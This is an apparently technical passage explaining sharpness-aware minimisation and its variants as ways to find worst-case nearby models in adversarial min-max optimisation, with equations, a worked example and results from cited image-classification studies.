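# Sharpness-aware minimisation as a way to find worst-case models in adversarial optimisation

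## What is a worst-case model, and why search for one?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network makes few errors on its training data. SAM also requires the errors to stay few after the most harmful small shift of those numbers. Finding that shift is itself an optimisation problem, which SAM solves approximately with one step that takes little computation. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues proposed the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to make image classifiers more accurate on new pictures. Researchers have since used the same step in problems where an optimiser must plan for a bad model it cannot observe, such as a network with a hidden fault or one that somebody else will train later.

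### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights, or parameters. Each setting of all the weights counts as a separate model, even when the network is otherwise the same.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. For a training set of $n$ examples, with inputs $x_i$ and right answers $y_i$, the training loss is the average

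$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,x_i,y_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the whole list of weights and $\ell$ for the penalty on a single example. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, picture this loss as a hilly landscape over the space of weight values. With two weights the picture is literal: each model is a point on a map, and its loss is the height of the ground there. With a billion weights the map has a billion dimensions, but distance keeps its ordinary meaning. To get the distance between two models, square the difference in each weight, add up the squares and take the root.

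Training is a walk downhill. The gradient, written $\nabla L(w)$, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Together the entries give the direction of steepest ascent, and the training algorithm steps the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

with $\eta$ setting the length of the step. Most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step; Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 as the usual size. The walk ends near a minimum, a low point from which every short step leads up. Large networks have many minima, and Foret and colleagues stress that two of them can have the same training loss and yet differ widely in generalisation, that is, in how well the model does on data outside the training set.

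### An adversary who changes the inputs

A model that does well on ordinary inputs can fail badly on altered ones. Someone can change a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and a good classifier will give it the wrong label. Adversarial training is a defence in which the network trains on inputs altered, within a limit, to raise the loss as far as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one min-max problem:

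$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The goal is to choose the weights that minimise the average loss when an adversary adds to each input $x$ the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The maximisation inside the brackets is the inner problem and the minimisation is the outer problem. The inner problem has to be solved again for each choice of weights, because a change that fools one model may not fool another.

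The learner picks a classifier first, and the adversary sees it before picking the changes. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that swapping the order can change the answer. Suppose one player picks $x$ to minimise $\sin(x+y)$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it. If the $x$-player goes first, the $y$-player can always bring the sine up to 1. If the $y$-player goes first, the $x$-player can always bring it down to −1. The order makes no difference when the payoff is bowl-shaped in the minimising player's choice and dome-shaped in the maximising player's, but neural network losses do not have this shape. A defender who publishes a classifier gives the adversary the advantage of moving second.

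To attack a classifier, the adversary computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights, and uses it to change the input so that the loss increases. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel up or down by the same amount, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and brings the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The learner then takes an ordinary training step on the altered inputs.

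Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the highest possible loss. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues tested this on small image datasets by restarting the ascent from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attackers would rarely find a much higher loss, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their experiment searched over inputs, so a search over weights, which is a far larger space, needs separate evidence.

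### Moving the adversary to the weights

Now let the adversary leave the inputs alone and shift the weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v).$$

The learner picks $w$, and the adversary adds the shift $v$, of length at most $\rho$, that raises the loss most. An altered input raises the loss on one example only, whereas a shift of the weights changes the loss on every example at once. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which combines the two attacks, calls the input attack a "local" worst case and the weight attack a "global" one. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* that the learner and the adversary now both act on the weights, which makes the min-max problem less straightforward than its counterpart on inputs.

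The model at $w+v$, after the adversary's best move, is a worst-case model. In general, a worst-case model is the member of a set of candidate models $C$ that has the highest value of a chosen loss:

$$w^{\text{worst}}\in\arg\max_{w'\in C}L_{\text{chosen}}(w').$$

The term "worst-case model" is meaningful only once both a loss and a set of allowed models are specified. If any model is allowed, there is usually no worst one. For example, reversing the sign of a classifier's last layer and then multiplying that layer by ever larger numbers keeps increasing the loss. The loss is needed to define what counts as worse, including which inputs matter. A classifier that labels every cat a dog but reads traffic signs perfectly would be terrible if the loss were measured on pictures of cats, and excellent if it were measured on pictures of traffic signs.

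Three candidate sets matter most for what follows.

**The ball** is the set of all models within radius $\rho$ of the current one, $\{w':\|w'-w\|\le\rho\}$. The formula above and SAM both use this set. Because it is defined only by distance, it may include models that no sensible training run would produce.

In the **low-loss set**, the candidates are all models whose training loss lies below a threshold, however far apart they are. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) fixed a "tolerable error" and counted every weight setting below it as an acceptable minimum. Current work usually calls this set the Rashomon set, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines it as every model whose training loss is less than that of a baseline model plus a margin $\epsilon$. Two models in the set can fit the training data almost equally well and still make different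 predictions about the same loan applicant. Because the threshold caps the training loss, the search for a worst-case model has to maximise a different loss, such as the error on a group of people whom the training data barely covers.

The **models that further training could reach** are all those that another party could produce from a given model with the data and number of training steps they are allowed. This set depends on the training procedure as well as the starting weights, so changing the learning rate or the number of steps changes which models are in it.

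The ball and the low-loss set can differ drastically. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights of one layer in such a network by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. The new model may lie far outside the ball around the old one, yet it has the same loss. The factor can be arbitrarily large, so the low-loss set is unbounded. A ball around a good model can also contain models with very high training loss, which the low-loss set excludes.

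### What people want such a model for

One reason to search for a worst-case model is to train against it. A team building a photo classifier can lower the highest loss in the ball around its current model, hoping that a model with no high-loss neighbours will also do better on new photographs. Foret and colleagues designed SAM for this purpose.

Another reason to search for a worst-case model is to plan for training that somebody else will do. Suppose a company removes dangerous knowledge from a language model and then publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can train the model further and may bring the knowledge back. Before release, the company would like to know the worst model that such training could produce. The worst model here is the one that best answers questions on the removed subject, so the chosen loss must be high when those answers are good.

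The last use is to find out how fragile a finished model is. Engineers round weights to fewer digits so that a network fits on a small chip, and attackers can flip bits in the memory where the weights are stored. Tsai and colleagues give both as practical reasons to study weight changes. A manufacturer that knows the worst error rounding could cause can judge how far it is safe to round.

### Why nobody can check every candidate

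If a search tried just two values for each of 100 weights, it would have to test about $10^{30}$ models. When LeCun and colleagues wrote *Deep learning* in 2015, a typical network could already have hundreds of millions of weights, and large language models now have many billions. For one billion weights, the number of models to test has about 300 million digits. Cleverer methods don't test every model, but Jin and colleagues note that finding the exact solution of a min-max problem with such irregular losses is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

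Random sampling is a poor way to search for a worst-case model. Keskar and colleagues found that around the most sensitive of their trained networks, the loss rose steeply in only a small share of directions, perhaps 5% of the space, and stayed fairly flat in the rest. Most of a random shift therefore goes in directions that barely change the loss. On one network that read handwritten digits, a search over all the weights found a rise in loss about 22 times as large as a search confined to 100 random directions. Even the wider search was inexact, because evaluating the loss took so much computation that they limited the search to ten iterations.

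The low-loss set poses the same problem. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls its exact computation for neural networks generally intractable and studies only the members that particular training procedures reach. Others sample the set by retraining from new random starts or, as in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), by perturbing a trained model's weights. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) points out that such a sample can only understate how much the members disagree. Similarly, any search for a worst-case model gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, so failing to find a bad model doesn't show that none exists.

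### Sharpness and the older search for flat minima

Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights move by at most the radius:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v)-L(w).$$

A minimum is flat if this number is small. Interest in flat minima began well before SAM, with the conjecture that they generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that looked for large connected regions of nearly constant error, and they gave a fuller account in their 1997 article. They argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because its weights can be written with fewer digits than those at a sharp minimum without breaking the network. Such a network is in that sense simpler, and simpler networks should overfit less. In a toy task with 200 noisy training points, the lowest achievable error was 9.27%.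 Ten ordinarily trained networks had errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained by the flat-minimum algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it.

Keskar and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks in 2016. They trained each of six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches holding a tenth of the training data. The large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by as much as five percentage points, and led to minima that were typically ten to a hundred times sharper. This was a correlation, and Dinh and colleagues soon challenged the interpretation with the rescaling trick described above. Rescaling two layers changes no predictions, so it cannot affect generalisation, yet it can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region does not solve the problem, because in the rectifier networks they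 analysed, that volume is infinite at every minimum they considered, which makes all of them equally flat.

Despite the objection, the correlation held in many experiments. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large 2020 comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which measures based on sharpness tracked generalisation more closely than any other measures tested. But the correlation does not always hold. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that standard methods for improving generalisation, including SAM, often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better accuracy on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also cites experiments in which flatness was associated with worse generalisation.

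Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what a shift of the weights could do to a model, since that question makes sense whether or not flat minima generalise better. The rescaling problem is harder to ignore, because two models with identical outputs can have very different neighbours at the same radius. The worst-case model in a ball therefore depends partly on how the network's weights are scaled across layers.

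## How does sharpness-aware minimisation find a bad model nearby?

The method starts from the min-max problem over the ball, to which Foret and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, a common ingredient of ordinary training too:

$$\min_{w}\;\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v)\Big]+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

Searching the ball for the inner maximum before each of thousands of training updates would take too much computation, so SAM uses a formula instead.

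### From the ball to a single step

Over a short distance a smooth loss is close to a straight slope. The first-order Taylor expansion expresses this:

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+v\cdot g,\qquad g=\nabla L(w).$$

To get $v\cdot g$, multiply the shift of each weight by the slope for that weight and add up the results. The first term, $L(w)$, is the same for every shift, so the adversary only has to make $v\cdot g$ as large as possible. Among all shifts of length at most $\rho$, the best one points along the gradient and uses up the whole radius:

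$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

This is the ascent step, and the model at $w+\hat v$ is SAM's estimate of the worst-case model in the ball. If the loss were linear, this step would raise it by exactly $\rho\|g\|$.

The learner now wants to lower the loss at the shifted model by changing $w$. A change in $w$ has two effects. It moves the shifted model along with it, and it also turns the ascent step, because the gradient at the new $w$ points in a slightly different direction. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

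$$\nabla L(w+\hat v)+\Big(\frac{\partial\hat v}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla L(w+\hat v),\qquad \frac{\partial\hat v}{\partial w}=\frac{\rho}{\|g\|}\Big(I-\frac{gg^\top}{\|g\|^2}\Big)H.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how the slope for each weight changes as any weight moves. For a network with a million weights, the table has a trillion entries. Software can compute the second term without building the whole table, but the extra work slows training, so Foret and colleagues drop the term. This leaves an ordinary gradient, taken at the shifted model instead of the current one.

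The whole algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute $g=\nabla L(w)$ on it.
2. Compute the ascent step $\hat v=\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at the shifted model, $g'=\nabla L(w+\hat v)$.
4. Go back to $w$ and update it: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,g'$.

The algorithm uses the shifted model only to compute $g'$, then discards it. Step 4 can use any standard optimiser in place of plain gradient descent. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

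### A worked example

Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12\,(10a^2+b^2).$$

The loss curves ten times as strongly along $a$ as along $b$. At the point $(0.1,\,1)$ the loss is 0.550 and the gradient, $(10a,\,b)$, is $(1,\,1)$. With $\rho=0.1$ the ascent step is about $(0.071,\,0.071)$, which gives the shifted model $(0.171,\,1.071)$, where the loss is 0.719.

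The straight-line estimate of the rise is 0.141, but the actual rise is 0.169 because the loss curves upwards. The true worst-case model in the ball lies at about $(0.187,\,1.049)$, further along the steeply curved direction, and has a loss of about 0.725. The ascent step therefore achieves 96% of the possible rise. It falls short because it relies on the gradient at $(0.1,\,1)$, which contains no information about curvature, and so shifts both weights equally.

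At the shifted model the gradient is $(1.71,\,1.07)$. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary training would go from $(0.1,\,1)$ to $(0.050,\,0.950)$, whereas SAM goes to $(0.015,\,0.946)$. SAM moves $b$ by almost the same amount as ordinary training but moves $a$ about 70% further. The uphill step raises the gradient most in the directions of greatest curvature, so SAM's update increases most in those directions.

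In this example the dropped term is $(0.225,\,-0.023)$. Including it would change the gradient to $(1.93,\,1.05)$, about four degrees away from the direction that SAM uses. The term exists only because the ascent step is approximate. Danskin's theorem implies that if the step reached the unique worst-case model, the gradient there would be the exact gradient of the inner maximum.

Foret and colleagues trained a small image classifier with and without the second-order term. The two versions of the update pointed in nearly the same direction for the first half of training, then diverged near the end. The version without the term had the lower error on new images. Foret and colleagues could not explain this and called for further study.

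### The bound behind the method

Foret and colleagues motivated the min-max problem with a theorem. Let $L_D(w)$ be the expected loss on new data, $L_S(w)$ the loss on a training set of $n$ examples, and $k$ the number of weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$L_D(w)\le\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L_S(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{k}}\big)^2\Big)+4\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}}.$$

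$\tilde O(1)$ covers small leftover terms. In words, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss in the ball plus a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. SAM's objective replaces that quantity with the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$.

The theorem assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not, on average, reduce the loss on new data. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for a fully trained model, though not for every setting of the weights. The proof considers a cloud of models made by randomly shifting $w$. The PAC-Bayesian bound, an established result from learning theory, limits the cloud's average loss on new data to its average training loss plus a penalty. By the assumption, the loss of $w$ on new data is no higher than the cloud's average. Nearly all of the cloud lies inside the ball, so its average training loss can hardly exceed the highest training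 loss in the ball.

The guarantee is vacuous for large networks. The proof assumes a loss of at most 1 and sets aside the case $\|w\|^2>\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$, where the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality holds for any model. With a million weights and 50,000 training images, that case includes every network whose weight vector is longer than about half the radius. For a radius of 0.05, the threshold is 0.024, far below the length for any trained network of that size. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but it does not certify the models the method produces.

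There is also a mismatch between the quantity in the proof and the quantity that SAM computes. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, separate three ways to measure the rise in loss around a model:

| Measure | Where the loss is taken | Its role in SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction sharpness | at the highest point in the ball | the stated objective |
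| Ascent-direction sharpness | at distance $\rho$ along the gradient | the approximation used to derive the algorithm |
| Average-direction sharpness | at distance $\rho$ in a random direction, averaged over directions | the quantity that the proof bounds first |

The proof uses the maximum only as an upper bound on the average. Taken at face value, the theory therefore supports lowering the average rise in loss, and the worst-case rise is a looser substitute.

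Minimising the three measures also leads to different models. Wen and colleagues prove this for a tiny radius when many models fit the training data perfectly and form a connected surface. Minimising the worst-direction measure leads to the model whose greatest curvature is smallest, while minimising the average-direction measure leads to the model whose curvatures have the smallest sum. Minimising the ascent-direction measure leads to the model whose smallest non-zero curvature is lowest, which is of little use to someone worried about the steepest direction.

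Wen and colleagues show that SAM lowers worst-direction sharpness when it computes its gradients from the whole training set. It does not minimise ascent-direction sharpness, because it drops the second-order term. Late in training, the gradient gradually lines up with the direction of greatest curvature, so the ascent step points where the loss rises fastest. With batches of a single example, SAM lowers average-direction sharpness instead. They illustrate the whole-dataset result with a loss that has four weights, two of which set the curvature along the other two. Whole-dataset SAM settled where the larger curvature was lowest, while gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss, with the second-order term kept, settled where the smaller curvature was lowest.

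These theorems describe the limit of a vanishing radius and a small learning rate. They do not cover the batch sizes people normally use, for which the alignment need not occur. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, object that a radius of 0.05 is not close enough to zero for the limit to apply. They replaced the ascent step with a step of the same length in a random direction. The random step reached 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 96.5% for ordinary training and 97.3% for SAM. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 82.3% for the random step, 81.2% for ordinary training and 83.5% for SAM. About half of SAM's gain therefore seems to come from moving away from the current weights in any direction, and the other half from moving uphill. The split is rough, because Tiwary and Aananth ran only the random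 version themselves and took the other figures from Foret and colleagues.

### The original experiments

In 2020 Foret and colleagues took image classifiers that other researchers had already tuned heavily and swapped only the training procedure. On the CIFAR sets they ran every configuration five times. A SAM update takes about twice the computation of an ordinary one, so they allowed each ordinary run twice as many epochs, or passes through the training data, and recorded the better of its two scores, at the normal length and at the doubled length. The extra epochs seldom helped much, except for networks first trained for only 200 epochs and for the largest network. SAM had the lower error in all fifteen configurations on both datasets. These are four of them, with test errors in per cent:

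| Network and training | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 200 epochs, basic image changes | 2.7 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 18.8 |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.6 | 1.9 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, AutoAugment | 1.4 | 1.6 | 10.3 | 10.6 |

AutoAugment distorts the training pictures in automatically chosen ways, and ShakeDrop adds random disturbance inside the network. Both are meant to prevent overfitting. SAM's advantage was smallest in the last row, where the network already used both, which suggests that SAM's effect partly overlaps with theirs.

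ImageNet is a far larger collection, with 1,000 classes. Foret and colleagues trained three residual networks on it, of 50, 101 and 152 layers, and obtained these top-1 errors, the percentage of images for which the network's first guess was wrong:

| Network | SAM, 100 / 200 / 400 epochs | Ordinary, 100 / 200 / 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 / 21.4 / 20.9 | 22.9 / 22.3 / 22.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2 / 19.4 / 19.0 | 21.2 / 20.9 / 22.3 |
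| ResNet-152 | 19.2 / 18.5 / 18.4 | 20.4 / 20.3 / 20.9 |

Training with SAM for 100 epochs takes the same computation as ordinary training for 200. In that comparison, SAM has slightly higher error on the smallest network (22.5% against 22.3%) and lower error on the two larger ones. SAM's advantage grows with longer training, because the two larger networks overfit between 200 and 400 epochs of ordinary training but keep improving with SAM.

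SAM improved accuracy most when some training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and tested on correctly labelled images. With 20% of the labels replaced, SAM reached 95.1% accuracy and ordinary training reached 84.8%. With 80% replaced, the figures were 77.9% and 26.2%. SAM also reduced sharpness. In one network without batch normalisation (a rescaling step that makes curvature hard to interpret), the greatest curvature at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

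Later work confirms that SAM raises accuracy, although the gain varies widely with the type of network. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 120 epochs and found that SAM raised accuracy from 77.35% to 77.99%. For a small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, accuracy rose from 74.26% to 79.17% over 300 epochs. They left out some strong image distortions to isolate the effect of the optimiser, and they gave ordinary training no extra epochs. On the transformer, SAM lowered accuracy on the training images by more than a point but raised it on the validation images by almost five points, as expected of a method that reduces overfitting.

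### Choosing the radius

The radius is the only new setting that SAM introduces. Foret and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets and judged each value on a held-out tenth of the training data. They recommend 0.05 as a default. This is a distance over all the weights together, so if a million weights shared the shift equally, each would move by only 0.00005.

The default radius of 0.05 works fairly well on clean data without tuning. Foret and colleagues further trained an existing classifier on eight smaller datasets, and sharpness-aware minimisation with this radius beat ordinary training on every one, though a tuned radius was often better. On a set of flower photographs, the error was 1.16% with ordinary training, 0.81% with the default radius and 0.63% with the tuned radius.

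With spoiled labels, the choice mattered much more. At 60% random labels, a two-stage version of SAM that retrains on its own predicted labels misclassified 47.1% of the validation images at a radius of 0.05, 8.7% at 0.1, 23.3% at 0.2 and 80.1% at 0.5. (The table of these results calls them accuracies, but they fit the other results only if they are errors.)

A good radius for one network is a poor guide to what will work for another. Zhong and colleagues settled on a radius of about 0.46 for their vision transformer with one optimiser and 0.7 with another, around ten times the usual default.

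A radius tuned this way gives the best accuracy on new data. Someone who wants to know what rounding or tampering could do to a finished model needs a radius that matches the size of the real disturbance, and there is no reason to expect the two radii to be the same.

### Why the shape of the ball matters

So far distance has meant the root of the summed squares, which makes the ball round. Foret and colleagues state their objective for a whole family of distances, the $p$-norms, in which $p=2$ is the round ball. For general $p$ the ascent step is

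$$\hat v=\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{|g|^{q-1}}{\big(\|g\|_q^q\big)^{1/p}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where the sign, absolute value and power apply to each entry of the gradient separately. At $p=\infty$ the ball becomes a cube, inside which every weight may move by up to $\rho$ on its own. The formula then shifts each weight by exactly $\rho$, up or down, as the fast gradient sign method does with pixels. At $p=1$ the whole shift goes to a single weight. In a test on CIFAR-10 the round ball gave better accuracy than the cube, and both uphill steps did better than random shifts.

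The round ball gives better accuracy, but the cube suits some purposes better. For example, rounding weights to a fixed grid moves each one by at most half the grid's spacing, so the cube describes the possible changes exactly.

Rescaling layers causes trouble for both shapes. In a network with two weights in a row, output $w_1w_2x$ and loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, the models $(1,1)$ and $(3,\tfrac13)$ compute the same function and have zero loss. Within a radius of 0.1, the loss can rise to 0.021 around the first and to 0.092 around the second. The sharpness differs more than fourfold because a shift of 0.1 is a much larger fraction of a weight of ⅓ than of a weight of 1.

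Adaptive SAM, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed in *ASAM*, solves this problem by measuring each shift relative to the size of the weight. The constraint becomes $\|T_w^{-1}v\|\le\rho$, where $T_w$ is a diagonal table of the absolute values of the weights. The ball turns into an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of large weights and short in those of small ones, and the ascent step becomes

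$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w g\|}.$$

Around $(3,\tfrac13)$ the ellipsoid reaches 0.3 in the first direction and 0.033 in the second. Every model in it is a rescaled version of a model in the ball around $(1,1)$ and has the same loss, so the highest loss is 0.021 in both regions. Kwon and colleagues prove that the highest loss nearby stays the same under any rescaling $A$ that leaves the loss unchanged, provided that $T_{Aw}^{-1}A=T_w^{-1}$, meaning the measure of distance has to shrink or stretch along with the weights. In practice they add a small constant to $T_w$ for numerical stability, which also lets a weight of exactly zero move but makes the invariance slightly inexact.

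They then checked whether the new measure tracked generalisation better. They trained networks with various batch sizes, learning rates, weight penalties and dropout rates (dropout switches off random units during training) and ranked them by sharpness and by the gap between training and test performance. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, ordinary sharpness scored 0.174 and adaptive sharpness 0.636. When only the dropout rate varied, though, the adaptive measure on the round ball did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

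### Distances that follow the loss

Adaptive SAM undoes one kind of rescaling. Other variants let the current state of the network define distance. If the squared length of a shift is $v^\top Mv$ for some positive definite matrix $M$, the best step on a straight slope is

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}.$$

SAM uses the identity matrix for $M$, and adaptive SAM uses $T_w^{-2}$. Fisher SAM (2022) uses the Fisher information matrix, so a shift counts as long if it changes the network's output probabilities a lot. That matrix has as many entries as the Hessian. As Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) point out in *Monge SAM*, in practice Fisher SAM therefore keeps only the diagonal, which leaves out how weights act together.

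Their own method, Monge SAM, measures distance along the loss surface instead of across the map beneath it. On a hillside, a walker who covers 100 metres on the map walks further than 100 metres on the ground, and the steeper the hill, the greater the difference. This corresponds to $M=I+gg^\top$, and the step simplifies to

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\|g\|^2}}\cdot\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The step to the nearby bad model points in the same direction as SAM's but is shorter, especially where the gradient is large. When the gradient is very large, this step shrinks to almost zero and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent.

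For the worked example at $(0.1,\,1)$ with $\rho=0.1$, the different shapes give these results:

| Ball | Ascent step | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Round (SAM) | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.719 |
| Cube ($p=\infty$) | (0.100, 0.100) | 0.805 |
| Adaptive SAM | (0.001, 0.100) | 0.655 |
| Monge SAM | (0.041, 0.041) | 0.641 |

The same value of $\rho$ moves the weights by a different amount in each row, so the losses are not a fair ranking of the methods. Depending on the method, "the worst model within 0.1" can be any of four different models. Adaptive SAM hardly changes $a$, the more sensitive weight, because $a$ is small.

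Jacobsen and Arvanitidis proposed Monge SAM to tackle the rescaling problem, and they show that its shorter step also eases another known weakness of SAM. Near the top of a hill in the loss, a long ascent step can land on the far side of the summit. The gradient there pushes the model back up towards the summit, so training gets stuck. The same happens at saddle points, which are low in some directions and high in others. In their analysis, training can get stuck at a point with a downward curvature of strength $c$ once $\rho/\|g\|$ exceeds $1/c$. On the loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$ with a radius of 1, SAM often ended at the saddle point $(0,0)$, and Monge SAM did so less often.

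A larger test continued the training of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. SAM's loss was 0.607 at the lowest of three learning rates and 4.852 at the other two, while Monge SAM's was 0.584 at all three. The value 4.852 is the natural logarithm of the batch size, 128, and is the loss a model would get by guessing which of 128 captions belongs to an image. Monge SAM's caution can also be a disadvantage. Starting from a classifier that fitted its training data but got only 48% of new images right, SAM with a radius of 0.05 moved to a much better region, while Monge SAM stayed near the bad model.

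Monge SAM still has the rescaling problem at a minimum, although Jacobsen and Arvanitidis describe it as invariant to reparametrisation. The gradient is zero there, so $M$ is the identity and the ball is the ordinary round one. The models $(1,1)$ and $(3,\tfrac13)$ therefore again get different sharpness values. In the experiments on this loss, Monge SAM moved along the valley of perfect models towards its flattest point, whereas adaptive SAM stopped at various places along it. The adaptive measure gives every model in the valley the same sharpness, since they are all rescaled copies of each other up to a change of sign.

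### Treating each layer as a matrix

All these distances treat the weights as one long list. A layer's weights form a matrix that multiplies the signal passing through, and Zhong and colleagues treat a shift in those weights as a matrix too. They measure it by its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. A shift with a spectral norm of 0.001 changes the layer's output by at most a thousandth of the input's length. They limit the shift in each layer separately, while SAM's single radius covers all layers together.

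To find the best step on a straight slope, write the layer's gradient as $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the gradient in each. The step keeps the directions and sets every non-zero strength to the same value:

$$\hat V_{\text{layer}}=\rho\,UV^\top.$$

If a layer's gradient has singular values of 10 and 1 in two directions, SAM moves the weights a tenth as far in the second direction as in the first. The spectral step moves them by the full $\rho$ in both. Computing an exact singular value decomposition at every update would take too long, so Zhong and colleagues approximate it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Biases and other weights that do not form a matrix are perturbed within an ordinary Euclidean ball with a separate radius.

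The same operation is at the heart of Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that many developers of large language models now use. Muon applies it to the downhill step. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested both ways of moving uphill with both ways of moving downhill, and measured accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Uphill step | Transformer, AdamW | Transformer, Muon | ResNet-50, SGDW | ResNet-50, Muon |
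|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26 | 74.95 | 77.35 | 77.05 |
| Round ball (SAM) | 79.17 | 79.97 | 77.99 | 77.84 |
| Spectral, layer by layer | 78.71 | 80.23 | 77.77 | 78.55 |

AdamW and SGDW are the usual optimisers for the two types of network. SAM's step helped about equally whether it was paired with Muon or the usual optimiser. The spectral step was the best choice with Muon but worse than SAM's without it. To test whether the gain came from giving each layer a separate allowance, Zhong and colleagues also gave each layer of the ResNet its own round ball. That version scored 77.49% with Muon, below SAM, so the improvement must come from the spectral norm itself.

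The spectral version's lead over SAM with Muon is small, at 0.26 points on the transformer and 0.71 on the ResNet. The spectral version had two radii to tune, which gave it 24 combinations on the transformer, while SAM had four values. The extra tuning can hardly explain the whole lead on the ResNet, where the layer-by-layer round balls had even more combinations and still lost. For every method, Zhong and colleagues chose the settings on the same validation images they used for the reported results. They have no settled explanation for why the two spectral steps work well together, and they did not test language models, where Muon is most common. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026), which also combines the two ideas, followed a few months later.

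The spectral ball does not solve the rescaling problem either. If one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, a fixed allowance becomes ten times smaller relative to the first layer and ten times larger relative to the second. Kwon and colleagues had already excluded layer-by-layer normalisation with the spectral norm from adaptive SAM because it does not meet their condition for invariance.

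## How close does the search come to the true worst case, and does accuracy matter?

In the worked example above, the ascent step achieved 96% of the possible rise in loss. With a steeper loss it fails. Take

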